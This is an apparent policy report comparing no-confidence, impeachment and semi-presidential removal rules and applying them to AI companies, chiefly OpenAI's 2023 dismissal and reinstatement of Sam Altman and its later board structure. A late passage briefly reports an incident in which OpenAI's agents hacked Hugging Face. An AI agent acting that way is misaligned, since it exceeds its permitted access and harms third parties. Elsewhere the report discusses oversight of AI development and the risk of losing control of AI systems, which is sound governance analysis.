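*Hire or Fire?* (Sieberer 2015) ranks the no-confidence rules of 25 European democracies by how easily parliament can remove a cabinet. Parliaments are weakest where they need a constructive vote, which must name a successor, backed by a majority of all members. They are strongest where they can dismiss a cabinet without naming a successor, as long as more members vote for the motion than against it. When a motion needs a majority of all members, anyone who abstains or stays away in effect supports the government. Parliaments that can also dismiss individual ministers score higher, because they can punish one person for a scandal without removing the whole cabinet.

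Sieberer then compared these powers with each parliament's say in choosing the cabinet. Parliaments with little formal say in who took office could usually remove the cabinet more easily. The same reasoning applies to AI institutions. A company board that can fire its chief executive at any meeting can recover from a bad appointment, while an agency whose head is secure for four years has to get the appointment right.

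### How often do votes of no confidence succeed?

Most no-confidence motions fail. *Cabinet Reshuffles and Parliamentary No-Confidence Motions* (Fleming, González-Bustamante and Schleiter, 2022) covers 16 parliamentary democracies over about 40 years up to 1999. It includes about 140 motions, from none in the Netherlands to 24 in Australia. Opposition parties propose most of these motions to draw voters' attention to the government's failings, and they rarely have the votes to win.

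In July 1962, the British prime minister Harold Macmillan sacked seven cabinet ministers at once. Labour called the reshuffle a confession of failure and proposed a motion of no confidence, which it lost comfortably. Fleming and colleagues found that reshuffles made no-confidence motions more likely only where one large opposition party could present itself as the next government.

The number of successful votes understates how much the procedure matters, because leaders often resign before they can lose one. Belgium's prime minister, Charles Michel, resigned in December 2018 when he faced a motion of no confidence. Thatcher and Johnson were forced out by their own parties, which knew that they could replace a prime minister without a general election. A rarely used removal power may therefore be working well or may be too hard to use, and the number of successful votes doesn't show which.

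### Does the constructive form keep governments in office longer?

Requiring a constructive vote, in which parliament must agree on a successor before it can remove a prime minister, probably makes governments last longer, though by how much is unclear. *L'elisir di lunga vita?* (Improta 2022) used survival analysis, which estimates how the risk of an event changes over time, to study how governments end. Governments survived longer where parliament needed a constructive vote, but the rule reduced only the risk of endings that politicians choose, such as an early election. This makes sense, because no voting rule can prevent a scheduled election or a prime minister's death.

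In *Government Termination and Government Stability*, Rubabshi-Shitrit and Hasson expected the constructive vote to help more governments complete their terms and to reduce changes in which parties govern. They also warned that a stable government is not necessarily an effective one.

Only a handful of countries use the constructive vote, and most adopted it after a dictatorship, when they were changing many other things too. Germany also has a rule that keeps most parties with under five percent of the vote out of parliament, which makes majorities easier to form. Some of the stability people credit to the constructive vote may come from that rule.

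Belgium adopted the constructive vote of no confidence in the 1990s, when it was already an old democracy. Belgian governments still collapsed in 2010 and 2018 after a coalition partner left. Germany's coalition broke up in November 2024, and Olaf Scholz then called a confidence vote he expected to lose, to get an early election. The constructive vote protects a government from opponents who agree only on being against it, but it does little for a government whose own members have fallen out.

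*Reconsidering Constructive Non-Confidence for Canada*, which reviews the experience of six European countries, concludes that the rule would make Canada's parliament more stable, but would also strengthen the executive's dominance over parliament and make leaders who take over mid-term seem less legitimate.

West Germany's attempt to replace its chancellor in 1972 shows how narrow the margins can be. On 27 April the conservative leader Rainer Barzel tried to replace Willy Brandt, whose majority had shrunk as deputies changed sides. Barzel needed 249 votes and got 247. It later emerged that East Germany's secret police had paid a deputy from Barzel's own party to withhold his vote, which the secret ballot had concealed. The next day Brandt's budget failed on a tied vote. He had kept his job but could not govern, so in September he deliberately lost a confidence vote to bring about an early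 election, which he won.

In 1982 the Free Democrats, a small liberal party, left Helmut Schmidt's coalition and joined the conservatives. In October the two groups elected Helmut Kohl with 256 votes, and West Germany had a new chancellor the same day. Voters had not chosen this coalition, so Kohl soon arranged to lose a confidence vote so that an election could confirm him in March 1983.

Spain's case was the least expected. In May 2018 a court convicted former officials of the governing People's Party in a large corruption case and found that the party itself had benefited. Pedro Sánchez, whose Socialists held only 84 of the 350 seats, proposed himself as prime minister. A week later the lower house voted 180 to 169 to replace Mariano Rajoy with him. The other five attempts by 2023 to remove a Spanish prime minister this way, three before this one and two after, all failed. Sánchez won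 because seven other parties preferred him to Rajoy. Most of them promised him no further support, and within a year he lost a vote on his budget and called an election.

### How often does impeachment succeed?

Impeachment proposals are common but rarely lead to removal. Between 1990 and 2018, legislators in 61 countries made at least 210 proposals to remove 128 heads of state. Legislatures passed an impeachment vote 22 times, and ten presidents lost office through impeachment. Nine more left before the process was complete. When a removal succeeded, the opposition usually controlled the legislature and won over some of the president's own side.

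The grounds for impeachment are often broader than the word suggests. In 2017, 43 of 68 presidential and semi-presidential democracies allowed removal for crimes, but seven also allowed it for general dissatisfaction with the president. Paraguay's constitution allows it for "bad performance" in office. In June 2012 its Congress used that clause to remove President Fernando Lugo in about a day, with two hours for his defence. This was close to a vote of no confidence with a two-thirds majority, and neighbouring governments condemned it.

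Aníbal Pérez-Liñán, a political scientist who studied these crises in Latin America, argued in a 2007 book that they had become a substitute for military coups. Soldiers had mostly stopped overthrowing governments, but presidents were still being forced out, and civilians replaced them under the existing constitution. He found that presidents were in most danger when scandal or economic trouble brought large crowds into the streets and they lacked a "legislative shield", meaning enough loyal legislators to block their removal. Linz had called fixed terms too rigid, but Pérez-Liñán's cases suggest that legislatures found ways to cut them short.

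Removal has seldom damaged democracy in the short run. Six of the ten countries had the same score two years after the removal as two years before it on Polity, an index that rates how democratic a country is on a 21-point scale. Two scored higher and two scored lower. However, the index misses a lot. Brazil's score did not change, despite the bitterness that followed Dilma Rousseff's removal in 2016. These ten presidents had also lost nearly all their support in the legislature, so we can infer little from their cases about what would happen if a narrow majority removed a popular leader.

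### South Korea and Peru

South Korea's National Assembly has impeached three presidents, and the Constitutional Court has removed two of them. In 2004 the court reinstated Roh Moo-hyun after 63 days because his violations of the law were not grave enough to justify removal. In 2017 it unanimously removed Park Geun-hye for letting a friend who held no public office influence the government and extract money from companies. The court upheld some of the charges against her and rejected others, which made it hard to portray the decision as merely political.

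On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Within hours, members voted to end it. Their first attempt to impeach him failed four days later because most of his party boycotted the vote, but a week after that 204 of the 300 members voted yes. The vote suspended Yoon from office, and the prime minister, Han Duck-soo, became acting president.

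Three of the court's nine seats were empty, so a single judge's dissent could have put Yoon back in office. Han refused to fill the seats, and the Assembly impeached him too. His replacement, the finance minister, appointed two judges. The court removed Yoon on 4 April 2025 by eight votes to none, and voters elected Lee Jae-myung president on 3 June. The procedure worked, but it took 111 days from the Assembly's vote to the court's ruling. It also depended on who was acting president, much as appeals at the World Trade Organization depend on whether members block the appointment of judges.

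Peru's Congress can remove a president for "permanent moral incapacity", which nobody has defined, with 87 of its 130 votes. No court confirms the decision. Pedro Pablo Kuczynski survived one such vote in 2017 and resigned in 2018 before he could lose another. Congress removed Martín Vizcarra in November 2020. The president of Congress, Manuel Merino, took over and resigned five days later, after two protesters died. Congress removed Pedro Castillo in December 2022, hours after he announced that he was dissolving it. It removed Dina Boluarte in October 2025, with more than 120 votes and none against.

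José Jerí, then president of Congress, replaced Boluarte and lasted four months. In February 2026 Congress censured him as its head, which also removed him from the presidency. Censure required only a simple majority, and the 75 votes for it would not have been enough to remove him in the usual way. Peru had eight presidents between July 2016 and July 2026. Voters elected a new president in 2026, along with a Congress of two chambers instead of one.

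Peru and South Korea both require a two-thirds vote, so the size of the majority does not explain the difference. In Peru the grounds for removal are vague, there is no outside judge, and twice the presidency passed to the head of the legislature that had voted for removal. In South Korea an election follows removal, and the legislators who vote for impeachment cannot be sure their side will win.

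### Two kinds of mistake

Any removal rule can fail by leaving a dangerous leader in place or by removing a sound one. Ohnesorge (2021), a law professor who compares impeachment systems, judges them by whether they are under-inclusive (the first failure) or over-inclusive (the second).

Making it harder to remove a leader legally can push people towards worse methods. In 2009, President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras had lost the support of most politicians, including many in his own party, over his plan for a vote on rewriting the constitution. Congress had no power to remove him, and the only legal route was a criminal trial in the Supreme Court. Instead, soldiers took him from his home and flew him to Costa Rica. In Ecuador in 1997, legislators lacked the two thirds they needed to impeach President Abdalá Bucaram, so they declared him mentally incapacitated, which took a simple majority. He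 was eccentric, but few people thought he was incapacitated.

Making removal easier catches more dangerous leaders but also removes more sound ones, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose that in 1,000 years of leaders' service, dangerous leaders hold office for 20 years and sound leaders for 980. A rule that makes removal easy removes 80 percent of the dangerous leaders and, by mistake, 5 percent of the sound ones. A rule that makes removal hard removes 40 percent of the dangerous leaders and 0.5 percent of the sound ones.

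| | Dangerous leaders left in place | Sound leaders removed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy rule | 4 | 49 |
| Hard rule | 12 | 5 |

About three quarters of the leaders removed under the easy rule are sound, because sound leaders are much more common than dangerous ones. The easy rule removes eight more dangerous leaders than the hard rule and 44 more sound ones, so it is the better rule if leaving a dangerous leader in place is more than 5.5 times as bad as losing a sound one.

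That condition is easy to meet for the head of a company that might release a model capable of helping with a biological attack, but it may not be for the head of a small agency that mostly publishes reports. The ratio also depends on how good the replacement is. If a capable deputy can take over immediately, dismissing a sound leader does little harm, so preparing a successor makes it safer to have a rule that allows easy removal.

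### Why assemblies hold back

Assemblies use these powers much less often than they could, mostly because doing so can hurt their own members. In many parliamentary systems a successful no-confidence vote leads to an early election, and the members who voted for it may lose their seats. Prime ministers use this as a threat. In July 1993 Conservative rebels helped to defeat John Major's government over a European treaty. The next day he made the issue a matter of confidence, and the rebels gave way because an election would probably have put Labour in power.

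The French National Assembly came within 18 votes of dismissing Sébastien Lecornu's government in October 2025. Most Socialists withheld their votes after he offered to suspend an unpopular pension reform, and many deputies also feared that Macron would call an election that the far right might win. This fear of an election was useful because it pushed both sides towards a bargain. But it can also protect a bad leader, because legislators weigh their own prospects as well as the country's.

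Peru is an example of a weak deterrent. After Congress removed President Castillo, his vice-president took over. Protesters demanded an early election, but Congress repeatedly refused to bring the next one forward, so its members kept their seats. By contrast, among presidential and semi-presidential constitutions that specify whether a removal triggers an early election, about three quarters require one, though usually only for the presidency.

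Party loyalty also makes leaders harder to remove. A party that removes its own leader admits that it chose badly, and leaders can punish members who move against them. In 1991, Sri Lanka's president, Ranasinghe Premadasa, expelled members of his party who had supported a motion to impeach him. Under the constitution, they then lost their seats in parliament.

Company directors who dismiss a chief executive don't face an election, but they can lose their seats, as three of the four who dismissed OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 did. Part-time directors with other careers may also fear the publicity and lawsuits. Trustees who choose their own successors have less to lose, which should make them bolder, but it also means nobody punishes them for a foolish dismissal.

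### Four questions for any institution

The people who write removal rules for an AI company or agency should answer four questions in advance, because it is hard to agree on fair answers once people know whose job is at stake. The answers below are this report's own inferences from evidence about national governments.

Requiring overseers to give a reason for dismissing a leader protects the leader from dismissal on a whim and gives a court something to check. But the overseers may lose trust in a leader before they can prove anything. For example, a chief executive might repeatedly give the board incomplete safety results, and each omission might look innocent on its own. A rule that demanded proof of misconduct would leave the board in the position of the Honduran Congress. It makes more sense to let overseers dismiss a leader without proving fault, and require them to publish an explanation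 soon afterwards. The dismissal would not depend on the explanation, but staff, investors and regulators could use it to judge the people who made the decision.

A full constructive vote, which removes a head only by electing a successor, suits an organisation that cannot safely go without a head for even a few days. Its weakness is that opponents must agree on a successor while the current head is still in charge and can find out who it is. Brandt remained West German chancellor in 1972 because his challenger, Barzel, fell two votes short. Under a lighter rule, the overseers would review a named deputy every year, and the deputy would take over automatically if the head were dismissed. The deputy should not be an overseer. Otherwise, someone who votes for the dismissal might gain the job, as the heads of Peru's Congress did.

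A removal procedure should limit the leader's ability to retaliate before the vote. Spain's constitution stops a prime minister from calling an election once a motion of censure is pending. *Constitutional parliamentarism in Europe, 1800–2019* finds that European constitutions have increasingly protected government and parliament from interference by each other. An AI company could similarly freeze its board's membership from the moment a director proposes dismissing the head until the vote. Where the head holds most of the shareholder votes, as at Meta, this rule would do little unless it also bound the shareholders and nobody could change it quickly. A head who expects to lose could also delete records, copy a model's weights or dismiss the safety staff who supplied the evidence, so overseers need the power to suspend the head's access to the company's systems at once.

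Leaving an accused leader in charge until the case is decided risks further abuse of power. South Korea's President Yoon had already used soldiers against the legislature that was supposed to check him. Suspending the leader is safer, but it gives power to someone nobody chose for the job. The interim head of an AI company should keep existing products running and be able to halt a model, but should not release a more capable one or replace the people investigating the old head. The interim period also needs an end date. South Korea must hold an election within 60 days of removing a president, but its court officially has up to 180 days to decide on removal, and AI companies now often release several models in that time.

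## What did the failed removal of OpenAI's chief executive show?

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and four days later agreed to take him back. The directors had almost complete formal power. OpenAI was a nonprofit with a commercial subsidiary, and the nonprofit's board governed both. Like most company boards, it could dismiss the chief executive at will. The directors also chose their own successors, so no shareholder or voter could punish them. Few parliaments face so few formal consequences for removing a leader.

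### From Friday to Tuesday

Three of the board's six members worked for the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. On 16 November Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026).

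OpenAI (2023) published the decision the next day, a Friday. The board wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this had hindered its work, and that it had lost confidence in him. It gave no example. Brockman lost his position as chair and resigned from the company that evening.

Over the weekend other executives and Microsoft, the largest investor, pressed for Altman's return. Murati soon took his side, and her text messages indicate that she used her new position to rehire him. On Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. It also issued a second statement, again without examples, blaming Altman's "lack of transparency" for undermining its supervision. Shear promised to investigate the dismissal process, which he said had "seriously damaged our trust", PYMNTS reported.

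Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI unit. On Monday OpenAI's employees sent the board a letter, reproduced in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, threatening to follow the two men unless every director resigned and the board reinstated both. They added that Microsoft had promised a job to anyone who came. Fortune (2023) counted more than 500 signatures that day. By Tuesday at least 725 of about 770 employees had signed, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too, although he had voted for the dismissal.

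Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal. Altman came back as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-head of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, along with the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers. Microsoft gained a seat as a non-voting observer. Altman wrote in a message to staff on 29 November, which OpenAI published, that the company had not lost a single employee.

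The directors won concessions in return. The letter had demanded that all of them resign, but D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman and Brockman returned without their board seats, and the new board agreed to commission an outside review. The old directors could bargain because nobody else had the legal power to replace them. According to California Insider, a lawyer at a 2026 trial questioned Altman about his own conditions for returning, which included the old board's removal and a say for Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, over the new one.

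### What the review and the trial added

The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024, the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion and that their public statement was accurate. It also found that they had rushed the decision, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

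Taylor and Summers, who oversaw this review, both got their board seats through the deal that brought Altman back. They were more independent than anyone else available because neither had been on the old board, but a finding that Altman had to go would have undone that deal. OpenAI released only a summary of the review, and on the same day the board declared full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat.

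The public learned much more in the spring of 2026, when witnesses at the California trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI described under oath what the board had kept to itself in 2023. Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018, argued that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity to enrich insiders, and asked the court to remove both. A jury rejected the suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about the charity, so the verdict does not settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

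In a 52-page document for the independent directors, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He had considered the removal for at least a year, and he said in a deposition that he had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman. Most of his screenshots came from Murati, and he did not check her accounts with the other people involved. He later attributed the haste of the removal to the board's inexperience.

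Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Toner had learned of a similar case, in which Altman told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4 when it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. McCauley testified to "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman denied trying to deceive the board and attributed the matter to "misunderstandings" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

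This testimony is compatible with WilmerHale's finding that safety was not the cause, though the two seem to conflict. The directors believed that they could not rely on what Altman told them, including what he said about safety checks. They did not claim that a particular model was dangerous, but a board needs reliable information from managers to judge safety.

### Why did the removal fail?

One explanation is that the directors had no real successor. They had chosen Murati, but she had made no commitment. Toner testified that Murati would not serve as interim chief unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and that Murati did not see that her own support would have done so. According to Toner, as quoted by Field, Murati was waiting to see how things would turn out. On the Saturday the directors were already discussing a merger in which the leaders of a rival, Anthropic, would take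 over OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the merger and it did not happen, but directors with a firm plan would hardly have needed to discuss it. The staff did not know Shear, the directors' next choice.

Another explanation is the directors' silence. Employees complained in their letter that the directors had never backed up their allegations. While the board withheld its reasons, McCauley heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to describe the removal as "an evil coup". Toner gave her first long public account only in May 2024, according to Hetzner (2024).

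A fuller statement might have slowed the letter, because most of those who signed it knew nothing about the evidence. But it probably would not have been enough on its own, since Murati had supplied much of the evidence and Sutskever had written it up, and both signed anyway.

Murati and Sutskever both seem to have acted out of fear that the company would collapse. Murati argued in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted, according to Bloomberg, as relayed in ifeng's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Sutskever testified that he backed Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reported. The danger was real because the staff could leave while losing very little. An engineer who resigns alone loses a salary and perhaps some shares, but one who moves with 700 colleagues to a guaranteed job at Microsoft, under the same boss, loses much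 less. Staying had also become less attractive, because the dismissal threatened a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

Microsoft's offer made the threat more credible, though other companies would have hired many of the researchers. Murati asked Nadella for a public show of support so that the researchers would not go to "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk.

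The possibility of a mass move to Microsoft also weakened the directors' best argument. When executives warned them that the company would be destroyed, Toner answered that this could be consistent with the mission. She was right in principle, because the nonprofit's duty was to humanity, and closing a dangerous company might have served that duty. But if the directors had held out, they would have lost the company without ending its research, because the staff would have continued it at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could stop them.

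The board may also have been wrong to dismiss Altman. Sutskever said within days that he regretted his part. But David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert, testified that if the allegations were true, Altman had kept the board misinformed, which no nonprofit board should accept. Some of the evidence was second-hand, and most of it became public through a lawsuit in which both sides had billions at stake. People still dispute whether the dismissal was justified, but almost everyone, including Sutskever, thinks the board acted too hastily.

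Even if the board was clearly wrong to remove the chief executive, that would not explain why the removal failed. The employees had not seen the evidence, so their letter was not a judgment of it. They would probably have reacted the same way to a sound decision that the board explained just as badly.

### Would a constructive vote have helped?

The board's action resembled a constructive vote in form, since one document both dismissed Altman and named Murati as his replacement. If the rules had also required her signed acceptance, her doubts would have come out on 16 November. The directors would then have had to postpone the dismissal or drop it. That might have saved their seats, but Altman would still have been chief executive.

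Germany's constructive vote of no confidence works because the members of parliament who elect a new chancellor can then pass that chancellor's laws and budgets. Four OpenAI directors could name Murati chief executive, but they could not give her the researchers or the computing power from Microsoft that she needed to run the company.

The comparison with a parliament fails here. Neither the employees nor Microsoft had a vote, yet together they forced the reversal of a lawful decision in four days. Outsiders can put pressure on parliaments too. Liz Truss resigned as British prime minister in October 2022, about six weeks into the job, after her tax cuts alarmed bond investors. But government officials who resign leave the state's powers behind, while OpenAI's employees could have taken much of the company's expertise with them.

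A board that wants to replace the head of an AI company therefore needs more than a majority. Before it votes, it needs a successor who will defend the decision in public, a few senior researchers who will stay, and some assurance from whoever supplies the computers. Approaching these people is risky because one of them may warn the chief executive. Sutskever withheld his document from Altman because he expected Altman to make the discussions "disappear".

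The staff's influence protected a chief executive in 2023, but it could also restrain one if researchers refused to work on something reckless. If AI systems take over more of the research, as Davidson and colleagues expect, staff will be less able to do either, and a board's formal powers will matter more.

### The structure since October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the equity, worth about $200 billion by the estimate OpenAI's lawyer used at the trial. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general confirms the Foundation's power to appoint and remove every director. Like the founders of Meta and SpaceX, the Foundation has far more control than its economic stake would give it, but its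 legal duty is to a charitable mission.

| | November 2023 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can dismiss the chief executive? | The nonprofit's board | The company's board |
| Who chooses that board? | Its own members | The Foundation |
| Does the chief executive sit among the overseers? | Yes | Yes, on both boards |
| Who can halt a release? | The nonprofit's board, through its general authority | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, by an explicit power |

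The last row shows the most important change. Under the memorandum, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. In 2023 the directors tried to solve a problem of trust by removing the chief executive, and this provoked a revolt. Halting one release is a smaller step, and employees would find it harder to treat as an attack on the whole company. They might still resent it, since many own shares whose value depends on new models.

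The committee does not normally approve releases. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone designated in his place, then decides whether the model is safe enough. The default is therefore release, unless the committee steps in. Outsiders can hardly tell how well this works, because companies like OpenAI have to publish so little about how they govern themselves, as Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker.

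### Nearly the same people on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Altman is one of them, and Taylor chairs both boards. The two bank executives who became directors in July 2026 joined both boards at the same time. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the overlap a structural conflict of interest, because the same people must put a charitable mission first in one role and answer for investors' returns in the other. It adds that Taylor's company is an OpenAI partner and that Altman holds more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI.

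If the Foundation decides by simple majority, it needs six votes to remove a company director. Its two members who do not sit on the company's board would have to persuade four who do to overrule that board. The Foundation's power to replace the company's directors therefore adds little to what those directors could already do, so in Tsebelis's terms the company's board has largely absorbed the Foundation.

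Still, there is a reasonable case for letting the same people sit on both boards. The directors of 2023 were hampered by knowing too little, and people who attend the company's meetings hear about its plans early. Boards with different members can also quarrel, as Novo Nordisk's directors and the foundation behind the company did in 2025. A dispute over who represents the mission could paralyse an AI company at a bad moment.

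This case is strongest for ordinary business, such as budgets and acquisitions, and much weaker for safety, where the second body is meant to reach its own judgment. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, the only other Foundation director who isn't a director of the company, also attends the company's board as an observer without a vote. His position is a sensible compromise because he hears what the company's directors hear but has no duty to its shareholders. Any other Foundation director on the committee sits on both boards. Giving a majority of the committee's seats to people who aren't company directors would keep most of the benefit of the overlap and reduce the conflict of interest on safety, where it matters most.

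Christiano joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the memorandum's deadline for adding a second separate director. He is a prominent safety researcher who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three, figures he called subjective. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

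### The appeal of October 2026

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company said they had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". A week later they appealed in writing to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

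In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking to the press and say they dealt with outside groups as their jobs required. Korbak, for example, had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, while it investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The three did not ask for their jobs back. They wrote that OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside auditors, should not build models whose reasoning is harder for people to monitor, and should state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, so that nobody has to guess what might get them dismissed.

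The committee's power over safety procedures plausibly covers all three requests, but nothing in the memorandum, as Stokel-Walker describes it, covers dismissals. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. These agreements partly meet the first request, though OpenAI can still redact confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication.

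The dismissals matter for oversight even if OpenAI was right about the broken rules, because a committee of part-time directors depends on insiders for information and will hear less if they are afraid. The board's case in 2023 also rested on what two executives were willing to hand over. According to Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, California law protects employees who report to the government or within their own company, but not those who go to private outside groups. A worried researcher is therefore legally safer reporting inside the company than to such a group. But a report to the committee is more useful than one to a manager only if the committee's members can act independently of Altman.

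A stock market listing would change the pressures again. In May 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI was raising billions ahead of a possible listing at a trillion-dollar valuation, and ten state attorneys general have since asked the US securities regulator to examine Altman's business dealings before any listing. A listed company has to disclose more, which would address part of Aprill's complaint. But its share price would react within minutes if the committee halted a major model or the board dismissed Altman, and by then most employees could have much of their savings in the stock.

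## What happens when two authorities both claim to govern?

Altman's supporters in 2023 had plenty of influence but no legal right to run OpenAI. A dispute is harder to end when both sides have a valid claim to decide, which Linz called dual legitimacy. Such rivals can coexist for a long time. The US president and Congress have had separate mandates since 1789, and on most days neither questions the other's right to act, because the constitution gives them different jobs. Conflict starts when two authorities claim the same decision, and the one they are most tempted to claim is the choice of who runs the government from day to day.

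### One master or two

More than 50 countries have semi-presidential constitutions. In the premier-presidential form, only the legislature can dismiss the prime minister. In the president-parliamentary form, the president can too, so the prime minister answers to both.

Robert Elgie's *Semi-Presidentialism* (2011) explains why it matters whether a president can dismiss the prime minister. In a premier-presidential system the president cannot, so the best chance to influence the government is to bargain with the legislature before the government takes office. If the president forces an ally on an unwilling legislature, it will vote the ally out and the president will get the blame. The legislature could insist on its own candidate, but then it alone would answer for whatever went wrong. Both sides therefore have a reason to make a deal and keep it.

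Under the president-parliamentary form, either the president or the parliament can end a deal at any time. Each can tolerate the other's choice of prime minister while waiting for a better moment. Shugart and Carey described the result as a game of appointment and dismissal with no stable end.

The deal can break down when both sides are overconfident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the president values an ally as prime minister at 10, a compromise candidate at 6 and the legislature's favourite at 0, while the legislature values its favourite at 10, the compromise candidate at 6 and the president's ally at 0. The president expects to do better by dismissing the compromise candidate if he or she thinks the legislature is more than 60 percent likely to give way. The legislature can reason in the same way about the president. If each side thinks the other is that likely to give way, both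 will break the deal, although they cannot both be right. If a fight lowers each side's payoff by 2, each must think the other is more than 80 percent likely to give way before breaking the deal, so the harm from fighting gives some protection against overconfidence.

Mauritania's president and parliament had such a conflict in 2008. The elected president replaced the prime minister with a close adviser, and in July members of the president's own party joined a motion of no confidence. The new prime minister resigned before the vote, and the president reappointed him at once. In August the president tried to dismiss several generals, who overthrew him the same morning. Mauritania was also very poor and had a long history of coups, so its constitution was at most part of the cause.

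### How the two forms have fared

Elgie counted how many periods of democracy ended in collapse under each form. Researchers disagree about which countries are democracies, so he repeated the count with five tests of democracy.

| Test of democracy | Collapses where the president can also dismiss the prime minister | Collapses where only the legislature can |
|---|---|---|
| Polity index, low threshold | 12 of 25 (48%) | 3 of 28 (11%) |
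| Polity index, high threshold | 8 of 19 (42%) | 3 of 24 (13%) |
| Freedom House, "free" or "partly free" | 17 of 34 (50%) | 5 of 32 (16%) |
| Freedom House, electoral democracies since 1989 | 11 of 19 (58%) | 4 of 27 (15%) |
| Yes-or-no test used by Cheibub and colleagues | 7 of 18 (39%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The five tests often disagree about which democracies collapsed, which makes their agreement about the gap more convincing.

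Ambitious leaders may choose the president-parliamentary form because they already intend to dominate, in which case the constitution is a result of their ambition. Elgie tried to control for this with the winner's vote share in the country's founding presidential election, reasoning that a landslide winner can dictate the rules. The gap remained, but the measure is crude, since a would-be autocrat can also win narrowly.

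He then allowed for income, growth, ethnic divisions, the number of parties and other factors. At any given time, democracies with the president-parliamentary form were about 9 to 12 times as likely to collapse as the others. The size of this difference is much less certain than its direction, because he estimated the effects of 14 or 15 factors from only 11 to 15 collapses. When he dropped the factors that seemed not to matter, the estimates fell to between 5 and 9 times, and the lowest was only weakly significant.

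Kim (2014), in *Semi-presidential systems can provide democratic benefits for new democracies*, weakens the conclusion further. He studied new semi-presidential democracies between 1974 and 2009 and found that the president-parliamentary form led to more changes of prime minister and more attempts to impeach presidents, but not to more breakdowns. His omission of older breakdowns cannot explain why he disagrees with Elgie, whose result also holds for the years after 1989. There were so few breakdowns that judging two or three countries differently may change the answer.

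Kim did find that democracy was weaker where presidents had more powers of any kind. Broader comparisons of constitutions show a similar pattern. On several indexes of democracy, premier-presidential countries score about as well as parliamentary ones, while president-parliamentary countries score worse than every other type, including purely presidential ones. But those comparisons include dictatorships, whose rulers tend to give themselves strong constitutional powers.

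### Weimar Germany

The Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, had a president-parliamentary constitution. Voters elected the president, who appointed the chancellor, but the chancellor also needed the confidence of parliament, the Reichstag. According to the Bundestag's history *The Weimar Republic*, the president could also, as a counterweight, dissolve the Reichstag and issue emergency decrees with the force of law. The Reichstag could annul these decrees.

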